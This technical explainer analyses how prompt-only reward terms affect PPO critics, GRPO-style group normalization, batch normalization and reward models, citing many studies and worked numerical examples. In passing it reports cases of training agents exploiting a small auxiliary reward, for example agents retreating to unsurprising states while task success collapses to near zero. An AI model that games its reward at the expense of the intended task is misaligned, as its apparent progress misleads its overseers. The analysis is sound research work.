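With the bonus partly learned, the update on this batch lowers the probability of all of A's responses, including three correct ones, and raises the probability of all of B's, including three wrong ones. Over many batches, these shifts largely average out within each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation has a more lasting effect. The unlearned part of the bonus raises the standard deviation of the advantages from 0.43 to 0.59, which narrows the gap between a correct and a wrong response from 2.31 to 1.70. Prompt A's learning signal therefore shrinks by about a quarter, even though A has no bonus.

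### When the critic's error becomes bias

Let e(s) be the critic's error in state s, its prediction minus the true expected return. With γ = 1, collecting terms in the GAE formula shows that the errors change the advantage of token t by

−e(s_t) + (1 − λ)·[ e(s_{t+1}) + λe(s_{t+2}) + λ²e(s_{t+3}) + … ],

where the sum stops at the state just before the last token. The first part depends only on text that precedes token t. That makes it a valid baseline, since Schulman and colleagues prove that a baseline may depend on any earlier states and actions. The bracket contains errors about text that comes after token t, and token t affects that text, so the bracket can favour some tokens over others. Setting λ = 1 removes it. The advantage is then free of bias however wrong the critic is, whereas a λ below 1 introduces bias whenever the critic is inaccurate in a way that later text can influence.

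An error that depends on the prompt alone is safe at any λ if all responses have the same length, but it can bias the policy if lengths vary. If the critic misses 0.8 of the bonus everywhere, the formula adds 0.8·λ^k to the advantage of a token with k more tokens after it (the proof by Wu and colleagues contains the same factor, up to a shift in the exponent). At λ = 0.95, a token that ends the response gains 0.8, while a token in the same place gains 0.48 if ten more follow and 0.005 if a hundred more follow. The policy can choose between these tokens, so underestimating a positive bonus favours stopping early, and underestimating the size of a negative one favours writing on. This happens because the error is constant during the response but falls to zero at the end, where V is zero by definition.

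Errors that vary with position can do much more harm. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve competition mathematics with long written reasoning. They followed two common practices, setting λ = 0.95 and starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, and this one tended to give lower scores to earlier, less complete text. The critic's predictions therefore rose along the response, which made the δ's positive and gave the earliest tokens the largest positive bias. Responses became much shorter and accuracy fell, although the rule-based checker that supplied the reward was unlikely to prefer short answers.

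Their remedy is to first train the critic on responses from a fixed policy until it predicts well, then use λ = 1 for the critic's training targets while keeping λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages. With both changes, the score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025) adopts both.

The change to the critic's targets also affects how the critic learns c(x). With λ below 1, the final reward enters the target for a token k positions earlier with weight λ^k, which is 0.6% at 100 tokens for λ = 0.95. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own predictions, so the critic learns the bonus first near the end of the response and needs many updates to learn it at earlier tokens. Until then, its error varies from token to token, and this variation biases the policy.

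Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can be used in the policy's advantages without adding bias. Their derivation correctly drops the subtracted V(s_t), but the remaining expression still contains the critic's predictions for later text. Schulman and colleagues' analysis contradicts the general claim, as does the collapse in length that Yuan and colleagues report.

Some recent training runs avoid the problem by setting γ and λ to 1. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) does this and also moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate loss. With a single reward at the end, the advantage is then that reward minus V(s_t), and a c(x) that the value function hasn't learned adds only noise.

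There is an exception when the trainer discards some responses. Many trainers leave responses that hit the length limit out of the policy update, because a reward for unfinished work is unreliable. The scores of the remaining responses then average to the gradient of log P(C) instead of zero, where P(C) is the probability of finishing within the limit. Zhou, Mang and colleagues use this identity in their analysis. A critic that misses 0.8 of a bonus therefore adds 0.8 times this gradient, which steadily pushes the policy towards finishing. That may be welcome, but the bonus was not meant to cause it, and a negative offset would push the policy away from finishing.

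### How quickly critics learn the term

In one respect, c(x) is easy for the critic to learn, because it is the same at every token of a response. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that critics are best at learning this kind of signal. They stopped responses at intermediate points and sampled many continuations from each to estimate the chance of success directly. This chance often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat.

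Part of the explanation is in the critic's loss. With γ = λ = 1 and one final reward R, every token in a response has R as its target. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

(average prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions within the response.

The second part penalizes any variation between tokens, even when the true chance of success varies. A prompt-only term affects only the first part, and its correct value is the same at every token. A critic can therefore absorb c(x) well even if it is poor at assigning credit to single tokens.

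The critic does need time to learn the bonus. Zhou, Mang and colleagues show that, for a critic whose output is a linear function of its features, the expected squared gradient is proportional to the squared prediction error plus the variance of the returns. For prompt B, a bonus that the critic has not begun to learn contributes 2² = 4 to the squared error, while the variance of the returns is only 0.19, so the bonus dominates the critic's early updates on this prompt. If the trainer also clips the norm of the critic's gradient, a few prompts with large unlearned offsets reduce what the critic learns from every other response in the same update. Zhou, Mang and colleagues limit this effect to fewer responses by splitting each batch into four parts and clipping the gradient of each part separately.

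Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show how a bad critic can slow learning until it improves. They trained a language model with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For about the first 150 steps, the critic did worse than a constant prediction, the policy's gradients were unusually large and the success rate stayed low. Training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand sped up learning, as did replacing its output with the average return early on. On FrozenLake, a grid game, they added random noise to a critic that had already converged, and performance fell steadily as the noise grew. This is good evidence that critic error itself harms performance, though the test used random errors rather than the systematic ones that an unlearned c(x) produces.

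Warming up the critic works particularly well for prompt-only terms, because c(x) doesn't change as the policy improves. But the critic must also predict the term for new prompts. It may be able to infer a difficulty bonus from a problem's text, while a reward model's arbitrary offset may follow no pattern the critic can learn.

Trainers often monitor the critic through its explained variance, which is 1 minus the variance of (return − prediction) divided by the variance of the returns. A prompt-only term can make this number misleading. Without the bonus, a critic that predicts the exact success rates of prompts A and B has an explained variance of 0.25. With the bonus, a critic that predicts the bonus but gives both prompts the same success rate reaches 0.67. Explained variance also doesn't detect an error that all prompts share, because adding a constant doesn't change the variance. In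 the 60% example, the advantages +1.3 and +0.3 have the same variance as +0.5 and −0.5 but produce a far noisier gradient.

Pan and colleagues use the sign of explained variance to choose between the critic and the average return as the baseline. Their method beat both PPO and GRPO on all four of their tasks. However, they compute explained variance separately for each prompt's responses, so an offset shared by those responses does not affect it. The method can therefore keep using the critic even when the critic has failed to learn most of c(x).

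### Critics that share layers with the policy

So far, the critic's mistakes have reached the policy only through the advantages. But in some designs the policy and critic share most of their layers, with one output for token probabilities and another for the predicted return. The trainer then minimizes the policy loss plus η times the critic loss, where η is a fixed weight, and both losses change the shared layers.

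Let h be the features that the shared layers compute, and let the critic's output be V = w·h, where w is a vector of weights. The gradient of the squared error (V − R)² with respect to h is 2(V − R)w. If the critic has yet to learn 0.8 of the bonus, V − R averages −0.8, so the updates keep moving the features in the direction of w until the critic predicts the whole bonus. The token probabilities depend on the same features, so the policy changes too, unless moving h along w raises every token's logit by the same amount.

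Averaging over more responses doesn't remove this effect, because the critic's gradient contains no score term that would average to zero. The change in the policy also has no particular connection to what the designer wanted from the bonus. The effect can't occur when the policy and critic are separate networks. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, train and store the critic as a separate model.

### Equivalent rewards, different updates

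Wu and colleagues formally object to PPO's sensitivity to reward terms that depend only on the prompt. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function δ(x) of the prompt, a difference that human comparisons cannot reveal. They call an algorithm invariant if equivalent rewards lead to identical policy updates on the same prompts and responses. Their Theorem 2 states that PPO is not invariant when the critic has the same initialization under both rewards. For separate policy and critic networks, the proof holds the critic fixed and adds δ(x) to the reward, which shifts the advantages and therefore changes the policy update.

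The definition is strict because it concerns the update on one particular set of samples. An algorithm can fail it even if δ(x) has no effect on the expected gradient. Plain REINFORCE without a baseline also fails it.

The theorem also depends heavily on its condition about initialization. If γ = 1 and δ(x) is added to the critic's output from the start, the advantages and the critic's errors don't change, so PPO makes the same updates as before. Wiewiora's result about initial Q-values has the same structure. The theorem therefore shows that PPO depends on how well the critic's initial values match the reward's arbitrary level, which is a narrower claim than that PPO prefers the wrong policy.

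Their alternative, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and weights the update by the difference between their rewards. Any δ(x) cancels in the subtraction, and no critic is needed. They tested it on summaries of forum posts and on a dialogue dataset, with policies of 1 and 6 billion parameters. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons. P3O's average reward was also higher (−0.30 against −0.61), though it had moved further from the starting model (a KL of 9.8 against 7.0). Across training, P3O achieved more reward than PPO at the same KL.

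These experiments compare whole algorithms. Unlike PPO, P3O uses pairs of responses, drops the critic and GAE, gives all tokens of a response the same weight and clips differently. Any of these differences could explain the gain. A direct test of how much the theorem matters in practice would be to train PPO twice on the same reward model, once with an added δ(x), and measure how far the two policies diverge. Wu and colleagues don't report such a test.

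### Removing the offset before training

A simpler solution is to remove the offset from the reward before PPO begins. Liu and colleagues note that practitioners either normalize the reward model or use it only for comparisons. In 2022, OpenAI normalized the reward model for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, by shifting its scores by a constant so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

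Subtracting a single constant removes the average offset but leaves the differences between prompts. In the two-prompt batch, subtracting the average bonus of 1 turns offsets of 0 and 2 into −1 and +1. For a critic that has not yet learned the offsets, this reduces the total squared error from 4 to 2.

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample up to five responses per prompt from the initial model before PPO starts and average their reward-model scores. During training, they subtract this average from the reward of every response to that prompt. The reward model's offset for the prompt is in both the reward and the average, so it cancels. The average depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is equivalent to the old one.

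With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, an independent reward model scored responses from PPO with the term above those from ordinary PPO in 54.4% of cases on general dialogue, 74.0% on summaries and 51.8% on safety-related dialogue. The figure for general dialogue fell to 49.2% with only one stored response per prompt. One response gives a noisy estimate of a prompt's usual reward, and the error stays in the reward as a new offset for the critic to learn. The gains tended to be larger on prompts where the initial model had scored poorly.

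Shen, Zhang and colleagues say the method penalizes uncertain rewards and gives less weight to difficult tasks, among other effects. They base these claims on a theorem about the average value of the new reward. The policy gradient doesn't depend on that average, and subtracting a fixed number per prompt can't change any prompt's expected weight in the gradient. Of the effects they list, only the reduction in variance follows from the subtraction.

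The experiment isn't a clean test of subtraction either, because it also multiplies the new reward by the running average of the original reward divided by that of the new one. This changes the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty, and therefore which policy is best. The multiplier also depends on any constant offset in the original rewards, which subtraction alone would remove. If the original rewards average 1, adding 10 to all of them makes the multiplier eleven times as large. The divisor is also close to zero at the start of training, because the policy still matches the model that supplied the stored responses.

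### A critic against a group average

*Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (bin Javaid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison of baselines. Its policy, AMORTIX, receives a molecular core, or scaffold, and adds atoms and bonds to it. The scaffold serves as the prompt. Some scaffolds lead easily to high-scoring molecules and others never do, so each has its own typical reward even without an added bonus. This difference in reward level poses the same problem for a baseline as c(x) does.

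The study trained the policy in three ways. One version used REINFORCE with a shared baseline for all scaffolds, and another used PPO with a critic. The standard version subtracted the average reward of the molecules grown from the same scaffold, but did not divide by the standard deviation. The versions were compared on Kinase MPO, a task that combines activity against two proteins with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. The shared baseline scored 0.475 ± 0.120, PPO scored 0.552 ± 0.015, and the standard version scored 0.619 ± 0.004. These are means and standard deviations over three divisions of the scaffolds into training and test sets. The shared baseline was therefore unreliable as well as worse.

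Over 23 objectives the differences were smaller.

| Baseline | Mean score | Best on | Average standard deviation across divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.512 | 0 of 23 | 0.072 |
| Critic | 0.527 | 5 of 23 | 0.013 |
| Group average | 0.570 | 18 of 23 | 0.004 |

On most objectives the group average won by little, and a few large wins account for much of its lead.

The study also measured how much of the variance in rewards each baseline removed. Over the second half of training, group averages removed about 95% on Kinase MPO, 86% on JNK3 and 71% on GSK3β. The last two tasks each target a single protein. Most of the variation in reward therefore came from the scaffold and not from what the policy did with it. The critic removed about 23% of the variance on Kinase MPO and none on GSK3β, and on JNK3 it increased it by 21%. A global baseline removes none by construction.

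The scores roughly follow this pattern. The critic beat the global baseline on Kinase MPO, where it removed some variance, and scored slightly lower on the other two tasks, where it removed none. The variance figures come from one run per method, and the global baseline's scores on those two tasks vary too much between divisions for the small gaps to be meaningful. Still, the critic only had to predict a typical reward from the starting structure, and after half the training it had removed at most a quarter of the variance that a simple average did.

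## What does the term do under GRPO and its variants?

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for training language models to reason. GRPO removes prompt-only terms completely, without a critic that must first learn c(x), but it also removes some things that designers put into the reward on purpose.

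### The cancellation in each group

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Let r_i be the task reward of response i, and let r̄ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's task rewards. Adding c to every reward raises the mean by c as well, so

(r_i + c) − (r̄ + c) = r_i − r̄.

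The standard deviation depends only on distances from the mean, so it stays at σ. The advantage is therefore (r_i − r̄)/σ with or without the term.

Group centering removes c from every advantage, whichever policy wrote the responses. This is a stronger result than the one about the average score, which is zero only in expectation and only for responses from the policy itself. Han and Hu showed that adding a constant to the reward shifts the gradient when a trainer clips the importance ratios. Group centering avoids this shift because it removes the constant before the ratios are applied.

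Two close relatives of GRPO have the same property. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out") subtracts b_i, the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses, which also contains c. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the two differ only by a constant factor. The group's total reward is r_i + (G − 1)b_i, and dividing this by G gives the mean, so

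r_i − r̄ = (G − 1)/G · (r_i − b_i).

In a group of four, Dr. GRPO's advantages are three quarters of RLOO's. Including the reward of the response being scored in the group mean therefore only makes the update smaller, so it isn't a reason to reject the mean as a baseline.

In the two-prompt batch, A's task rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and B's are 0, 0, 0, 1. The bonus adds 2 to each of B's rewards, making them 2, 2, 2, 3. This raises B's mean from 0.25 to 2.25 but leaves its standard deviation at 0.433. The advantages below are the same for a bonus of any size.

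| Responses | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct (three) | +0.577 | +0.25 | +0.333 |
| A, wrong (one) | −1.732 | −0.75 | −1 |
| B, wrong (three) | −0.577 | −0.25 | −0.333 |
| B, correct (one) | +1.732 | +0.75 | +1 |

(Some code computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G. GRPO's values are then ±0.5 and ±1.5, and the bonus cancels just the same.)

The term c cancels only if every response in the group receives the same value. A random bonus drawn separately for each response wouldn't cancel, and neither would a term that ranks the responses against one another.

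### Terms that have become constant

A difficulty bonus gives the policy nothing to learn from on problems it never solves. If all four responses to B are wrong, their rewards are 2, 2, 2, 2 and every advantage is zero, as it would be for 0, 0, 0, 0. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G task rewards in a group are equal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, that is 66% of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal.

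The same algebra applies to a reward term once it stops varying between responses. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) proves this for a total reward that adds an auxiliary component f(t) to a correctness reward, where t is the training step and f equals a constant C from some step onward. From that step, f raises the mean by C and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the GRPO advantage is the same as for the correctness reward alone. If f depended only on the training step, as the notation suggests, it would cancel from the first step and the assumption that it becomes constant would be unnecessary. The proposition is useful when f also differs between responses early in training.

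Format rewards often stop affecting the policy during training. Suppose a response earns 0.5 for putting its answer inside the required tags. At first only some responses do this, so the reward varies within groups and teaches the policy to use the tags. Once every response uses them, correct responses earn 1.5 and wrong ones 0.5, which gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The format reward still raises the training curve by 0.5, but nothing directly reinforces the tags until a response leaves them out.

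### Prompt weights disappear too

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes a positive factor w(x) that multiplies the whole reward. The factor scales both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation:

(w·r_i − w·r̄) / (w·σ) = (r_i − r̄)/σ.

GRPO therefore makes the same update for the reward r as for w(x)·r + c(x), except for a very slight difference because most code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Dr. GRPO and RLOO remove only c(x). If a designer triples B's rewards, B's advantages under Dr. GRPO go from −0.25 and +0.75 to −0.75 and +2.25, while under GRPO they stay at −0.577 and +1.732.

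The natural way to repair a difficulty bonus that every response receives is to give it only to correct responses. B's correct response then gets 3 and its wrong ones get 0, which is the original reward multiplied by 3. With a right-or-wrong reward and no other terms, the repaired bonus therefore produces the same GRPO update as the faulty one. The repair works under Dr. GRPO, and it also changes the GRPO update if the reward has other components, such as format, because correctness then counts for more relative to them.

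*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* encountered this cancellation while developing KAPPO, a method for improving pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so a small gain in p raises pass@k much more on a hard problem than on an easy one. The paper proves that ordinary single-attempt training under a KL penalty reaches the best policy for pass@k if each prompt's right-or-wrong reward is multiplied by this slope, evaluated at the optimal policy's success rate p*. For k = 4, the factor is 0.06 for a prompt with p* = 0.75 and 1.69 for one with p* = 0.25, a 27-to-1 ratio that GRPO's division removes entirely.

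The paper's simplest remedy is to multiply the advantages by the factor after the division, instead of multiplying the rewards before it. The GRPO loss scales in proportion to the advantages, even with clipping, so each prompt's contribution changes by exactly the intended factor. A trainer can also drop the division, or leave the reward unchanged and divide the prompt's KL weight by the factor. The paper calls multiplying after the division an empirical extension, because its proof is for the expected-reward objective, and GRPO with the division doesn't follow that objective's gradient.

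The experiments don't test the remedy. For mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the paper adapts training methods other than GRPO. It adapts GRPO only for programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed and the transformation is nonlinear. Standard-deviation normalization undoes shifts and scaling but not nonlinear transformations, so this version of GRPO doesn't need the remedy.

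GRPO discards the designer's weights but applies its own. Bay and Yearick show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update is exactly the average score of the group's correct responses minus the average score of its wrong ones, multiplied by σ under GRPO and by σ² under Dr. GRPO. With one correct response in eight, σ is 0.33, and with four in eight it is 0.5, so the harder prompt gets 66% of the easier one's multiplier under GRPO but only 44% under Dr. GRPO. On Big-Math, dividing by σ raises the share of the implicit objective's gradient that falls on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

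Ge and colleagues defend the division as an adaptive step size. They prove, for a simplified policy and problems with a single correct answer, that the reward variance on a prompt bounds the curvature of that prompt's objective, so larger steps are safe where the variance is small. In their experiments on mathematics problems, normalizing per prompt beat both batch-wide normalization and no normalization for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion they couldn't distinguish the three. A designer who drops the division so that prompt weights take effect may therefore lose some performance on a small model.

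A designer can also emphasize certain prompts by sampling them more often, without changing the reward. Mahrooghi and colleagues train a small selector network to predict the standard deviation of a problem's rewards from its text, then train the language model mostly on the problems with the highest predictions. On a set of more than 3 million mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.3% to 52.6% at the same number of steps. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, accuracy rose from 16.0% to 20.0%. The selected problems tend to be moderately difficult, so the method wouldn't suit a designer who wants to emphasize the hardest ones.

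### Where batch statistics let the term back in

The cancellation depends on computing the mean within each prompt's group. Trainers that sample one response per prompt have no group to average over, so some use the mean of the whole batch. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods that normalize over the batch. The plain version subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, and it works with a single response per prompt. The version "with baseline" subtracts the group mean before normalizing over the batch.

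In the two-prompt batch, the bonus raises the batch mean from 0.5 to 1.5. A's correct responses still earn 1, so they go from 0.5 above the mean to 0.5 below it. The update now makes them less probable, although A has no bonus and its responses have not changed. B's wrong responses go from 0.5 below the mean to 0.5 above it.

The shift averages out over many samples but adds noise to each estimate, as it does with a critic that has not learned the bonus. We can calculate how much noise it adds from the one-logit formula in the first section if we treat the batch mean as a fixed baseline. For each of the two prompts, the bonus increases the distance between the batch mean and the best baseline from 0.25 to 1.25. The variance of a single-response estimate is proportional to the square of this distance, so it becomes 25 times as large.

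Dividing by the standard deviation has a further effect, whose size depends on which rewards are used to compute it. The bonus raises the standard deviation of the raw rewards from 0.5 to 0.866 because it adds variation between prompts. The standard deviation of the group-centered rewards is 0.433 with or without the bonus. The table gives the advantages without and with the bonus for three combinations.

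| Responses | Batch mean, raw batch deviation | Group mean, raw batch deviation | Group mean, centered batch deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct (three) | +1 → −0.58 | +0.50 → +0.29 | +0.58 → +0.58 |
| A, wrong (one) | −1 → −1.73 | −1.50 → −0.87 | −1.73 → −1.73 |
| B, wrong (three) | −1 → +0.58 | −0.50 → −0.29 | −0.58 → −0.58 |
| B, correct (one) | +1 → +1.73 | +1.50 → +0.87 | +1.73 → +1.73 |

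Plain REINFORCE++ corresponds to the left-hand column, and the version with a baseline corresponds to the right-hand column. The middle column is an option in common training software. ModelScope's *REINFORCE++*, a documentation page for the training library ms-swift, gives the formulas for both batch-level settings that subtract the group mean. The library divides by the standard deviation of the original rewards if the user selects GRPO with batch scaling, and by the standard deviation of the group-centered rewards if the user selects REINFORCE++. A prompt-only term therefore affects training under the first value of this configuration flag but not the second.

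Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the TRL library, describes a similar choice. By default, TRL subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Users can turn off the division, which gives Dr. GRPO's advantages, or divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. The description of that last option doesn't specify whether the standard deviation is computed from raw or centered rewards, so anyone with large prompt-only terms would need to check the code of the version they run.

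In the middle column, every advantage shrinks to 58% of its former size and keeps its sign. A bonus of 10 would shrink them to about a tenth. How much this matters depends on the rest of the training setup. The usual optimizer, AdamW, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with AdamW, multiplying all rewards by the same factor leaves the updates almost unchanged, provided there is no KL penalty and the gradients are not so small that AdamW's stabilizing constant matters. Under those conditions, a steady shrinkage to 58% would have almost no effect.

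The proof assumes that the scaling factor stays constant throughout training, but the raw standard deviation changes with the mix of prompts, so a batch with an unusually wide spread of bonuses gets less weight than other batches. Even a constant factor matters when there is a separate KL penalty. Shrinking the reward part of the loss to 58% shifts the balance between the two as much as multiplying the KL weight by 1.73. The term then keeps the trained policy closer to the reference model, even though in theory it can't change the optimal policy.

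Hu, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model fitted to about 700,000 human comparisons. The level of this kind of reward is arbitrary for each prompt. Plain REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, and GRPO with four responses per prompt scored 46.8. The per-prompt offsets that remain after subtracting a batch mean evidently did no serious harm in that setup, but the researchers didn't measure how large the offsets were. Sampling one response per prompt also lets a batch of the same size cover more prompts, which may have made up for some of the noise.

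The paper also advises using rewards of −1 and 1 with the plain version, and describes the version with a baseline as equally suited to 0 and 1. The normalization formula doesn't explain this advice. Switching from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles every reward and subtracts 1, and normalizing by the batch mean and standard deviation undoes both changes. But in the plain version the reward also includes a KL penalty that doesn't double, so the advice may be about the strength of that penalty.

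### Terms that are nearly constant

A constant term contributes nothing under GRPO, but the effect of a nearly constant term depends on what else varies in the group. For example, if a format reward is worth 0.1 and three of four responses earn it, its effect depends on how the responses' other rewards vary.

| Task rewards | Format rewards | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
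| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1 | −0.50, −0.50, −0.72, +1.72 | −0.23, −0.23, −0.33, +0.78 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.03, +0.03, +0.03, −0.08 |

In the group with one correct answer, the format slip makes a small difference. In the group where every response fails the task, only the format reward varies, and GRPO scales up that variation when it divides by the group's standard deviation. A format reward of 0.001 would give practically the same advantages there, because its weight cancels just as w(x) does. TRL logs the share of samples whose group has a reward standard deviation of zero. A single format slip removes a group from that count, so someone reading the log can conclude that the policy is learning to solve a problem when it is only learning to format its tags.

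*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how destructive this can become. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as agents that act over many steps, for example in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and received a reward of 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. These rewards sum to at most 0.1 over an episode, whereas completing the task earns 10.

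Eleven runs that combined this reward with GRPO's ordinary normalization collapsed. The combination avoided collapse only in a synthetic environment, where training stalled instead. On ALFWorld, prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to about zero, because the agents had settled into situations where nothing surprising happened. The paper's title alludes to an old puzzle about why agents that minimize surprise don't retreat to a dark room and stay there.

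When tasks are hard, every attempt in a group often fails. The rewards in such a group differ only in the prediction term and in a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. If the prediction term accounts for most of the variation, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its coefficient. Wang tested this by setting the coefficient to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three cases, the largest advantages were between 7 and 9, with no trend, and success ended at 1% or below. When Wang removed only the division and kept the prediction reward, performance returned to the level of training without that reward. Skipping the all-fail groups helped only partly. Since the runs differ in one factor at a time, this is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse, at least for long tasks with rare success and small groups.

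An advantage of 7 is impossible in a group of four rewards, where the maximum is 1.73, or 1.5 if the code computes the standard deviation with G − 1. The trainer pooled the rewards from all steps of the four attempts, up to 200 in total, which allows advantages up to about 14. With this pooling, group centering cancels only a term that is the same at every step of every attempt. A bonus that depends only on the agent's current observation ignores the next action, but it differs between steps in the pool, so subtracting the mean does not cancel it.

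The 1999 theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't cover the prediction reward, even though the reward looks like that kind of shaping. Wang points out that the potential scores the policy's own predictions, so it isn't a fixed function of the state. The potential also doesn't return to zero at the end of the episode. Even a valid potential might have failed in this trainer, because the shaping terms cancel when summed over an episode and the trainer normalizes the rewards of single steps.

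Wang concludes that an added reward is dangerous because of its within-group variance while little else varies, not because of its size. Under a second proposition, the term becomes harmless if its variation becomes negligible next to the remaining variation, because its share of the advantage then goes to zero. This agrees with the result of Mahrooghi and colleagues. The term can still affect learning before then. A reward for progress in prediction, which should fade as the agent masters the task, levelled off before mastery and kept slowing the agent down. Wang's variance rule also wrongly flagged one reward as harmful, since its variance persisted without lowering the final result.

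### Normalizing each component separately

When a reward has several components, GRPO adds them up before normalizing. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this throws away information. With two responses and two right-or-wrong components, totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 1, −0.71 and +0.71, although the response with a total of 2 satisfied both criteria. GDPO instead normalizes each component within the group, adds the results, and normalizes the sum over the batch. Totals of 0 and 2 then give −1.41 and +1.41 before the batch step.

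A prompt-only component also contributes nothing under GDPO. Its distance from the group mean and its standard deviation are both zero, so code needs a small constant in the denominator to make the quotient zero instead of undefined. The batch step doesn't change this, because its inputs no longer contain the term.

Nearly constant components, however, gain influence in every group, not only in those where all responses fail. If one response in a group of G misses a format reward that all the others earn, its normalized format score is −√(G − 1), or −3.9 in a group of 16. Bay and Yearick's multipliers, σ with division and σ² without, give the average effect. If each response misses the format with probability 1%, the expected multiplier in groups of 16 is 0.037 with division and 0.009 with centering alone, so division makes the push towards the format about four times as strong.

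GDPO lets designers limit a reward component's influence with a weight, which it applies after normalizing the component so that the normalization doesn't cancel the weight. The last step, dividing by the batch standard deviation, can partly undo this. If every group in a batch fails the task, only the weighted format scores remain, and the division cancels their weight. The weight doesn't fully cancel if some groups have both successes and failures, because their task scores also contribute to the batch standard deviation.

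The extra influence can be useful. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. GRPO without the standard deviation learned correctness as well as the other methods but failed to converge on the format. GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both. Wang's agents would have done better if the trainer had ignored a small, easily satisfied reward, but here the designers wanted the model to learn the format, and the small reward for it needed amplifying.

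*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of the components and changes only what GRPO divides by. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the sum, which is dominated by the component with the largest variance. In the paper's example with three components, one supplies 91% of the variance. CorrGRPO instead divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations between components, counting each component's correlation with itself as 1. On programming tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO.

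A prompt weight w(x) still scales the advantages in CorrGRPO, as it does in Dr. GRPO, because correlations don't depend on scale. A prompt-only component has no variance within a group, so its correlations are undefined. The published code sets them all to zero, including the component's correlation with itself. Leaving that self-correlation at 1 would be an easy mistake. With one task reward and one difficulty bonus, it would raise the denominator from 1 to √2 and shrink every advantage by 29%, even though the bonus provides no learning signal.

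## What happens to the term in reward models and DPO?

GRPO removes a prompt-only term from rewards that already contain it. When the reward comes from human comparisons, the term cancels earlier, so a reward model's level for each prompt is arbitrary. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same cancellation to avoid a sum that is infeasible to compute.

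### What comparisons leave open

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two responses to a prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Adding c(x) to both rewards multiplies the numerator and both terms of the denominator by exp(c), so P stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove the same for rankings of more than two responses.

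To train a reward model, developers minimize −log P for the response that the person chose. Suppose the model scores the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so P is 0.69 and the loss is 0.371. Scores of 6.2 and 5.4 have the same gap, so they give the same loss and gradient. The gradient pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down with equal strength (0.31 each), so nothing in the loss pushes on their sum. That sum depends on the network's starting weights and how training on other prompts changes them.

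Liu and colleagues show in their statistical survey that when the score is a weighted sum of features, training amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its length, has a difference of zero in every comparison, so the data can't determine its weight.

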